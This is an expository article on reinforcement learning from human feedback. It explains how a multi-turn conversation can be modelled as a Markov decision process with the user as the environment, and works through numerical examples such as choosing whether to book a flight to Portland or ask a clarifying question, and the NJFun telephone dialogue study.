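# Multi-turn dialogue as a Markov decision process with the user as environment

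## Decision processes and how language models are trained from feedback

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of acting in steps. At each step, a decision-maker observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and the situation changes, partly because of the action. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, searches for good ways of acting in such processes by trial and error. Developers of chat assistants use it to adjust large language models, neural networks that continue a text piece by piece. A conversation can also be modeled as a Markov decision process, with the assistant's messages as the actions and the user as the environment that responds to them. Researchers increasingly train assistants for long conversations on this basis. The usual method of training from human feedback uses a simpler model, in which the process ends after a single response.

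### The parts of a decision process

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the parts of a Markov decision process with a thermostat that keeps a room at 70°F. The *state* $s_t$ is the room's temperature at step $t$, such as 65°F. The *action* $a_t$ is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* $r_t$ is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *transition* $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability distribution of the next state given the current state and action, which here depends on how fast the room warms and cools. The *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives each available action a probability in each state, and it is the only part that training changes.

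The last two parts of the description are the *horizon* $T$, which is the number of steps in an episode, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and at $\gamma = 0$, only the current step's reward counts.

A complete run of states and actions is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$. Its probability is a product in which the policy and the environment take turns:

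$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \cdot \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \cdot p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \cdot \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \cdot p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Training can alter every factor $\pi$. The factors $p$ belong to the room, and the thermostat affects the temperature only through what it does with the heater.

The Markov condition, built into $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, is that once the current state and action are known, knowing the earlier history does not improve the prediction of the next state. Whether this holds depends heavily on what the state includes. Suppose the radiator stays hot for a while after the heater goes off. Two rooms at 68°F may then behave differently because only one has a hot radiator, so room temperature alone is no longer a Markov state. Adding the radiator's temperature to the state fixes this. If nobody knows what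 to add, the state can include the entire history so far, which satisfies the condition by construction but yields states that almost never recur. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training conversational agents, does this for dialogue. Its state is the full history, and the user's message is the environment's output between two of the agent's actions.

### Return, value and advantage

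The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Since actions and transitions can both be random, the return varies from run to run, and the theory works with averages. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state when the decision-maker follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

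The *Q-value* fixes the first action as well. It is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid a_t = a,\; s_t = s]$$

The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a thermostat still decides by coin flip, and at 65°F turning the heater on leads to an average return of 6 and leaving it off to an average of 2. The value of the state is the average of the two, 4, so the advantages are $+2$ and $-2$. The advantage measures how an action compares with what the policy does on average in that state, so it always averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The advantage also depends on everything the policy does later. If the thermostat learns to behave better at 68°F, the Q-value of turning the heater on at 65°F changes too, even though the action itself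 is the same.

The Q-value splits into the reward now and the value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ runs over the possible next states. The sum averages their values because the next state may be uncertain. Lambert points out that when a language model is writing a response, the next state is certain, so the sum reduces to a single term. When the next state depends on a user's reply, it is uncertain again and the full sum is needed.

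### A language model as a policy

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given any text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That is already a policy in the sense above. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) spells out the correspondence: the state is the prompt $x$ together with the response tokens written so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition appends that token to the text with probability 1. This is the *token-level process*. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

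$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Appending a token involves no chance, so the prompt and the response determine every state in between. The intermediate states therefore add no information, and one can treat the entire response as one large action. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a training algorithm, explicitly takes this step and notes its drawback: the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. No procedure could compare them all, so training has to sample a few from the model and adjust their probabilities.

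### Learning a reward from comparisons

Unlike a thermostat's reward, which is easy to write down, a good answer to a question about grief or tax law has no known formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore learns the reward from people's choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often say which of two answers they prefer more easily than they can write an ideal one. They describe the standard procedure in three phases.

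In the first phase, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses, so that it answers questions rather than merely continuing the text. In the second, that model writes two responses to the same prompt, a human labeller marks the better one, and developers fit a *reward model* to many such choices. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this approach, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for the first phase, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), reports that InstructGPT's labellers typically ranked four to nine responses at once, so a single ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs.

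The link between a choice and a number is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

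Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Fitting it means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all the recorded pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected. The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point higher and about 1.31 when it scores it one point lower, so each mistaken ordering pulls the two scores into line.

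The formula assumes that each response has a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) describe this assumption as potentially limiting and build their own method directly on preferences. The labels are also noisy. Wang and colleagues report that in an early study by the AI company Anthropic, researchers and hired labellers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, a level the company accepted in exchange for more varied data.

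Both responses in a preference comparison answer the same prompt, so adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. The comparisons therefore show which answer to a given prompt is better, but they don't show whether one prompt is a better state to be in than another. This is harmless for isolated prompts, but it wouldn't be if an answer could affect which prompt came next.

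### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and it is most accurate on text like the text it was fitted to. In Anthropic's study, researchers split their comparison data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained language models against one of the two, and scored the results with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but at high rewards the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which means that part of the apparent gain came from that reward model's quirks. Larger reward models were considerably more robust to this problem.

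The usual safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood at the end of the first phase. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

with prompts from a dataset and responses from the model in training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy costs $2.3\beta$ points. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

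This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal trained model is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and differ by one point of reward, the higher-reward one becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the other at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as probable at $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero. Computing the ideal model exactly would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning or with direct preference optimization, which uses the same formula to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

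Lambert notes that many developers now switch off the penalty when they train models to reason, where the reward comes from checking an answer to a mathematics problem or running a program.

### A decision process with one step

In the procedure just described, a prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes one response and receives a score, and the episode ends. The next prompt also comes from the dataset and doesn't depend on what the model wrote. A problem in which an agent sees a context, acts once and receives a reward is called a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", among which a gambler has to choose. Lang and colleagues define it as a decision process with horizon 1. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls it "degenerate" because its only transition leads to the end of the episode.

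| Part | Thermostat | Response, token by token | Response as one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | Prompt and tokens so far | Prompt |
| Action | Heater on or off | Next token | Whole response |
| Transition | Physics of the room | Append the token | End of episode |
| Reward | 1 near the target, else 0 | Score after the last token | Score of the response |
| Horizon | Many steps | Number of tokens | 1 |

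The two right-hand columns describe the same training. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single score at the end, every token in a response has the same return, so the objective is the same whether we treat each token as an action or the whole response as one action.

When an episode has only one step, the Q-value of a response is its reward, the value of a prompt is the average reward of the model's responses to it, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus that average. None of these quantities depends on a later state, even when the prompt is a long conversation. *Single-turn training* treats the earlier exchanges as text to condition on and gives the whole reward to the next response. The calculation leaves out what the user does after reading that response.

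### How the policy changes

*Policy-gradient methods* sample actions from the model, then update its parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) estimates advantages using a second, learned network, and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does not use this second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

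None of these methods needs a formula for the environment. In the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability, the transition terms vanish because they do not contain the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The training program has to observe the next state, but it doesn't need to know how the environment works, whether that environment is a room, a piece of software or a person. The environment still affects the result through the return. When the horizon is longer than one step, training makes an action more probable if it tends to lead to states with higher rewards, regardless of how it does so.

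## What changes when a user replies

A language model generates every word of its response. The words that follow come from a user or a piece of software, and the model can influence them but not choose them. Whether this makes a conversation a new kind of decision problem depends on how the user or software produces those words.

### Inside one response

In the token-level process, each action $a_t$ is one token, and the next state is the text so far with that token added:

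$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness lies in the policy. The model may pick a different token on another run, but once it has picked one, the next state is fixed.

Suppose the only reward is a score $r(x,y)$ that arrives when the response $y$ to the prompt $x$ is complete, with no discounting. Every transition has probability 1, so only the token probabilities appear in the expected return:

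$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \Big[\prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big]\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward in a contextual bandit whose actions are whole responses. Conversely, any distribution over whole responses can be split into a probability for each token given the tokens before it. The two descriptions therefore allow the same expected returns, and the highest in both is the score of the best response, $\max_y r(x,y)$.

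Within a single response, choosing token by token has no advantage over choosing the whole response at once, because no new information arrives between tokens. Under the best policy, the value of a half-written response is the score it would get with the best possible ending. A model that always moves towards that ending produces the response it would have picked at the outset. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as building an "arm", the term for an option in a bandit problem, rather than moving through an environment.

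The paper takes the argument further for GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. It shows that if answers are scored only as right or wrong, the update closely resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with a positive weight on correct answers and a negative weight on incorrect ones. The derivation drops the reference penalty and assumes that probabilities change too little for GRPO's clipping to take effect. In experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, this fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO. The argument assumes that the state contains only the prompt and the model's own tokens, so it doesn't automatically extend to tasks in which someone else speaks between the model's messages.

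Text generation is also unusual in that only one sequence of tokens leads from a given prompt to a given text, whereas many routes through a maze can lead to the same square. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that this property is very rare even among deterministic processes. The paper uses it to prove that penalising a model for differing from the reference policy in the tokens it chooses is equivalent to penalising it for differing in the texts it reaches. The total penalty is also the same whether we calculate it by token or by response, because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

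A discount factor below 1 complicates the equivalence. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a score at the end of a 1,000-token response is worth about 37 per cent of its full amount at the first token, compared with about 91 per cent for a 100-token response. The matching bandit would have to favour short responses by the same factor. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma$ to 1, which avoids the issue.

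The two descriptions can have the same best return and still not be equally useful for training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that a model trained on preferences between whole responses also implies a score for each token. They altered a summary of a post about a job offer by raising the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and changing the position from entry-level to management. The token scores picked out the altered words. This is one illustration rather than a systematic test, but it suggests that training can use the token-level description to identify which part of a response made it worse.

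*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the main appeal of the bandit description as not having to explore how the environment behaves. The effect of appending a token is already known, but what a user will write next isn't known in the same way.

### The conversation process

Number the turns $k = 1, 2, \dots, K$ and let the user open with the message $x_1$. Before the assistant's $k$-th message, the *history state* is the whole conversation so far:

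$$s_k = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k)$$

The assistant writes a complete message $y_k$, which it draws from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$. The user replies with $x_{k+1}$, which comes from a probability distribution $U(\cdot \mid s_k, y_k)$ called the *user transition*. The next state is the history plus the message plus the reply:

$$s_{k+1} = (s_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

A turn consists of one message and the reply to it. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) define long conversations this way in *Regressing the Relative Future*, and emphasise that the transition is random because the human's response is. The action here is a complete message, although one could also treat each token as an action.

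The probability of a whole conversation again alternates between two sources:

$$p(\tau) = \rho(x_1) \cdot \pi(y_1 \mid s_1) \cdot U(x_2 \mid s_1, y_1) \cdot \pi(y_2 \mid s_2) \cdot U(x_3 \mid s_2, y_2) \cdots$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of opening messages. Inside a single response, all the factors in the place of $U$ equal 1. In a conversation they usually don't, and training can change only the factors $\pi$. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) recover the single response as a special case by making each action one token and letting the environment add nothing.

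In a car negotiation, one of the test tasks in *LMRL Gym* by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), the policy writes the seller's words and a second language model, serving as the environment, writes the buyer's. Both appear in one transcript, so a training program has to track who wrote what. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) train models to solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. They exclude the output's tokens from the training update because the model didn't choose them.

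The reward may come once, as a score for the finished conversation, or after every turn. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) use the second form in *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, and allow the reward to depend on the user's reply as well as on the assistant's message. The best message is then

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \sum_{x'} U(x' \mid s, y)\,\big[\, r(s, y, x') + \gamma V(s, y, x')\,\big]$$

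where $x'$ runs over the possible replies and $V$ is the value of the resulting history if the assistant continues as well as possible. The message affects the reward on the current turn, and it also affects the probabilities of the replies and so the states from which the conversation continues. A *myopic objective*, which counts only the current turn's reward, leaves out that later part.

No one can evaluate this formula exactly for real conversations because there are too many possible replies. A system can instead have a second model play the user and simulate many continuations before each message. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a search needed 740 seconds per turn to perform reasonably. Their own method represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers, learns how those numbers tend to change from turn to turn, and searches over them instead of over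 simulated text, which is about 70 times faster.

Chen and colleagues also explain why an ordinary network, which predicts the same single outcome every time, is unsuitable for the learning step. Under the usual squared-error training, its prediction moves towards the average outcome. If half of users accept an offer and half refuse it, that average may correspond to a lukewarm reply that nobody gives. The researchers therefore use models that can produce varied samples.

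### Tools, scripts and people

Some text that appears between two assistant messages does not behave like a user's reply. It can differ in whether it is random given the history and the assistant's latest message, and in whether it depends on what the assistant said.

The user's reply is random from the assistant's side, meaning that the transcript doesn't determine it, even if the user already knows what she will say. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, distinguishes a Markov decision process from a contextual bandit by whether the next state depends on the action. In its causal diagrams, only the decision process has an arrow from the action to the next state.

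| Source of the next text | Random given the history? | Depends on what the assistant said? |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter with known files and settings | No | Yes |
| User reading out questions written beforehand | Yes, unless the history reveals the list | No |
| Live web search | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary user | Yes | Yes |

Xiong and colleagues classify the code interpreter as deterministic because its output depends only on the programs the model has written. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same assumption for software engineering, where the model runs code and reads the feedback. If the assumption holds, a whole session with the interpreter reduces to a bandit, as a single response does. *REBEL* notes that its algorithms, although written for bandits, apply to any deterministic process if the complete sequence of actions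 is treated as the response. Each problem has some best sequence of programs followed by a final answer, and a policy that produced it without reading any output would score as well as one that read the output at every step.

A real model usually can't predict a program's output, so it has to run the program and read the result. The reduction to a bandit describes the best score available to a policy of unlimited ability, but a policy of limited ability still benefits from seeing the output.

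The assumption that the interpreter is deterministic also depends on the set-up. *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, divides the state into the interaction history and an environment state that holds databases, workspace files and the tools themselves. A command that lists the files in a folder can return different text on two machines even when the transcripts are identical. A program that reads the clock, draws a random number or queries a database that other people edit can also return different text after identical transcripts. Unless the history contains everything that affects the output, the interpreter's output is random given the history, as a user's reply is.

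When the user's questions are written beforehand, as in one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the assistant can't foresee the next question, but its answers don't affect what that question will be. If each turn's score depends only on the questions so far and the current answer, the conversation splits into separate one-step problems. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes training from human feedback in general as a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which actions don't affect the next state, which fits this case well. Earlier answers remain in the history, though, so they can still matter if a judge scores the whole transcript, for example for consistency.

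The results of a live web search depend on the assistant's query, and the same query may return different pages tomorrow. Users' replies likewise depend on the assistant's question, and two people with the same transcript may answer differently. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), a method for training assistants that use tools, puts users' answers and tools' results in the same slot of the state. The assistant chooses between asking a question, calling a tool and finishing the task. Using one slot is convenient, but its contents don't necessarily behave alike.

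*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) describes multi-turn tasks in general as standard decision processes with true environmental transitions, which seems too broad. The word "genuine" is more useful if reserved for transitions that are both random and dependent on the assistant's message, which here means the live search and the ordinary user. If either property is missing, a simpler problem has the same solution, at least under the conditions above. When the transitions aren't random, one can in principle choose the whole sequence of actions at the start, and when they don't depend on the assistant's message, one can answer each question as it comes and ignore the answer's effect on the next question.

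### A flight to Portland

An assistant that lacks information can guess or ask. Shani and colleagues use this choice to explain why single messages are hard to rate. People usually want a direct answer, but a rater can't tell whether asking a question was better without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does next. Abdulhai and colleagues observed in 2023 that even the best models rarely asked clarifying questions.

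Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to Portland." Given the history, the user means Portland, Oregon, with probability 0.7 and Portland, Maine, with probability 0.3. The right booking earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The assistant may first ask which city the user means. If the user answers, the delay reduces the reward by 0.1. A fraction $p$ of users leave when asked, whichever city they mean, and the reward is then 0. Rewards are not discounted.

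Booking Oregon at once is worth $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$. To value the question, start at the end. Once the user has named a city, the assistant books it and earns 1, less the 0.1 for the delay. A fraction $1-p$ of users get that far, so

$$Q(\text{ask}) = (1-p)(1 - 0.1) = 0.9(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is 0.81, so asking is the better first message. The two options break even when $0.9(1-p) = 0.7$, which gives $p = 2/9$, or about 22 per cent. Hu and colleagues train in the same backward order. They update the policy for the last turn first and work towards the opening, so each update accounts for the improved turns that follow it.

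A third option is to follow a fixed script, asking and then booking Oregon whatever the user answers. This is worth $(1-p)(0.7 - 0.1)$, or 0.54 at $p = 0.1$.

| What the assistant does | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 2/9$ | $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book Oregon at once | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask, then book the city the user names | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Ask, then book Oregon regardless | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

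The best first message depends on the user transition, since only people's reaction to a question differs between the columns. The request, the two cities and the reward for a correct booking stay the same. An assistant that has learned from patient users will therefore question impatient ones too often. The best message also depends on the assistant's confidence. If it believes the likelier city is right with probability $q$, asking is better when $0.9(1-p) > q$, so at $p = 0.1$ it should ask only when it is less than 81 per cent sure.

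Reacting to the reply also beats any plan fixed in advance when $p$ is below $2/9$. A fixed plan has to choose a city before the user replies, and the best such plan is to book Oregon immediately, with a value of 0.7. Adding a question without using the answer makes the plan worse, since the assistant incurs the delay penalty, loses some users and books the same flight. Only a policy whose second message depends on the reply can reach 0.81. Above $2/9$, the best policy doesn't ask, so it does no better than the best fixed plan.

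Reacting to the user's reply helps only because the assistant doesn't yet know something relevant. If the user had already mentioned a hotel in Maine, the assistant would know the destination from the history. Booking Maine at once would earn a reward of 1, and asking a question first could not increase it. In that respect, the assistant would be like a model writing a single response.

### Telling a good message from a lucky reply

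Random replies also make it harder to learn from finished conversations. Suppose $p = 0.1$. In one conversation, the assistant books Oregon at once and happens to be right, for a total of 1. In another, it asks and the user leaves, for a total of 0. Booking at once did better by 1 here, although it is worth 0.11 less on average. Luck accounts for the 1.11 difference from the average result, since booking scored 0.3 above its average of 0.7 and asking scored 0.81 below its average.

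Xiong and colleagues separate the two parts in their extension of direct preference optimization to several turns. If $u(\tau)$ is the score of a finished conversation, $\pi^*$ the best policy under the reference penalty and $V$ its value function, then

$$u(\tau) = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big( V(s_{k+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{k+1}) \mid s_k, y_k\big] \Big)$$

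Preference training can adjust the first sum, which depends on the assistant's messages. The value of the opening, $V(s_1)$, cancels when both conversations in a comparison start from the same message. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each reply left the assistant than expected. With a deterministic interpreter, this sum is zero, and the simple training loss, which contains only the first sum, is correct. With a human or another language model replying, Xiong and colleagues warn, the loss is biased and can't be relied on to reach the best policy. They suggest learning a separate estimate of $V$ to correct for the luck, but leave this to future work.

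More data doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because a comparison records which conversation was better but not by how much. In the Portland example, a correct immediate booking earns 1, while asking a question that the user answers earns 0.9. Since 70 per cent of immediate bookings are correct, a labeller who always picks the higher total will favour booking immediately in at least 70 per cent of comparisons between the two approaches, even though asking earns more on average.

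Gao and colleagues instead fit the size of the difference. They sample two messages from the same history, continue each conversation to its end, and use the difference between the final rewards as the target for least-squares regression. The best least-squares prediction is the average difference, so luck cancels out over many samples. In the Portland example, that average is 0.11 in favour of asking.

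## Whether a person can be treated as an environment

The user transition $U(\cdot \mid s_k, y_k)$ is a probability distribution that stands in for a person. Training an assistant with it involves four premises:

1. The next reply depends only on the visible history and the assistant's latest message.
2. The user transition is the same in training and in use.
3. The user does not adapt strategically to the assistant's policy.
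4. A conversation is a closed episode, with no effect on later ones.

Dialogue researchers worked with these premises long before large language models existed, and one early experiment with real callers gives some evidence about them.

### Telephone callers as the environment

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert first described dialogue as a Markov decision process in 1997. Their fuller account, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), treats every dialogue system as a sequential decision process with states, actions and a strategy. The process is a Markov decision process only under additional assumptions about transition probabilities and costs.

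In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, first published in 2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues applied the idea to NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. Callers named an activity, a town and a time of day, and a speech recogniser sometimes misheard them. NJFun could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one that named the information it needed. It could then check the caller's answer or move on. Seven variables, including the recogniser's confidence and any earlier trouble, summarised the conversation and gave 62 possible states. The system had two options in 42 of those states, so there were $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

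During training, NJFun chose between the options at random. Fifty-four AT&T employees phoned it with up to six set tasks each, which produced 311 complete dialogues. The researchers estimated the transitions by counting:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{times action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{times the system took } a \text{ in } s}$$

They then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. A dialogue earned $+1$ if the system searched its database for exactly what the task specified, and $-1$ otherwise. The resulting policy started with the open question, became more directive when it had to ask again, and mainly checked answers that the recogniser was unsure of. In 124 dialogues with 21 new callers, task completion rose from 52 to 64 per cent, just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). Callers' ratings did not change significantly.

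NJFun's transition counts pool all the callers, so its environment is a population rather than a person. A transition probability of 0.3 means that three in ten of the recorded dialogues in a given state moved to a particular next state, whatever each caller had in mind.

### Hidden intentions

Two people who type the same request may want different things, so their replies depend on something that isn't in the transcript. The dialogue still satisfies the Markov condition if the state is the full history.

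Let $z$ be the user's intention, and let $u(x' \mid s, y, z)$ be the probability that a user with that intention replies $x'$. The assistant chooses its message $y$ from the history alone, so $y$ reveals nothing more about $z$. Averaging over the possible intentions gives

$$U(x' \mid s, y) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\, u(x' \mid s, y, z)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the history and the latest message, which is all the Markov condition requires. A reward that depends on the intention can be averaged in the same way. After each reply, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

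$$P(z \mid s_{k+1}) = \frac{P(z \mid s_k)\, u(x_{k+1} \mid s_k, y_k, z)}{U(x_{k+1} \mid s_k, y_k)}$$

In the flight example, $z$ is the city, with probability 0.7 for Portland, Oregon, and 0.3 for Portland, Maine. Suppose the assistant asks about dates and the user says she wants a weekend by the sea. If 20 per cent of Oregon travellers and 60 per cent of Maine travellers would say this, the probability of the reply is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$. The probability of Maine rises from 0.30 to $0.18/0.32$, or about 0.56.

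The variable $z$ can also include mood, expertise or patience. If $z$ changes during the conversation, the update needs another averaging step, but the result still depends only on the history.

The derivation fails if whoever wrote the assistant's messages knew more than the transcript shows. Suppose a human agent sees a customer's home address on a screen and books the right Portland without asking. In the transcript, this looks like a successful guess. A model trained on such transcripts without the addresses would overestimate the value of guessing, because the agent's message was evidence about the customer's intention.

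Zhou, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient*, propose learning from customer-service transcripts without modelling the customer. Each episode is a single message, which their program compares with the human agent's message at the same point, adding penalties for database requests made too early or too late. The method needs no assumptions about the customer's next reply, but because each turn starts from the recorded conversation, it can't discover that a different message would have drawn a more useful reply.

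Singh and colleagues call the full transcript an obvious but impractical choice of state, since counting only works with states that recur. To check their 62-state summary, they generated 1,000 random policies and compared each one's predicted value with the average reward in the training dialogues that happened to follow it. The two were positively correlated, with a slope close to 1. This is reasonable evidence that the summary was adequate for NJFun, although few dialogues matched any one policy. However, NJFun needed only three pieces of information, and open-ended conversations have no comparable short list of what matters.

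The other drawback is that the policy has to infer the intention. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) makes this inference explicit. Its true state includes the intention $z$, but the assistant sees only observations that depend on that state. The policy therefore acts on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Williams and Young developed this approach for spoken dialogue in 2007. It suited telephone systems because recognition errors made even the caller's words uncertain.

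In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) credit the POMDP approach with robustness to speech recognition errors, but note that exact calculation is intractable. For example, NJFun's database covers nine kinds of activity and three times of day. With 500 towns, a caller could want any of 13,500 combinations, so a belief would be a list of 13,500 probabilities, and the policy would need an action for every possible list.

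Neural networks made it practical to use the text itself as the state. Jiwei Li and co-authors trained one for open-ended conversation in 2016, with rewards that included information flow and coherence. Abdulhai and colleagues describe language tasks as partially observable and use the full history as the state. In one of their tasks, the model has to infer a car buyer's hidden impatience from the buyer's messages. Such a model has no separate belief that developers can inspect, so when it sends a bad message, they can't easily tell whether it misjudged the user or judged her correctly and chose badly. If a conversation grows longer than the model can read, the beginning drops out and the derivation no longer applies.

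### Users who learn the system's habits

The user transition can change because different people start using a system or because the same people become familiar with it. Earlier research had found that newcomers to a telephone system did about as well as experts after two tasks. Singh and colleagues therefore compared task completion in the first two NJFun calls with completion in the last four:

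| | Random policy (training) | Learned policy (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 66% | 55% |
| Tasks 3 to 6 | 46% | 69% |

The researchers suggest that the learned policy suits experienced callers, who supplied most of the training dialogues. At face value, it gains 23 points with experienced callers and loses 11 with new ones, so it would do worse than random choice if newcomers made more than about two-thirds of the calls. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the loss among newcomers was not statistically significant and the tasks came in a fixed order, so the effects of experience and task difficulty can't be separated. Under the random policy, completion fell in the later calls, whereas practice should have raised it. The later tasks may have been harder, or callers may have struggled to learn from a system whose behaviour kept changing.

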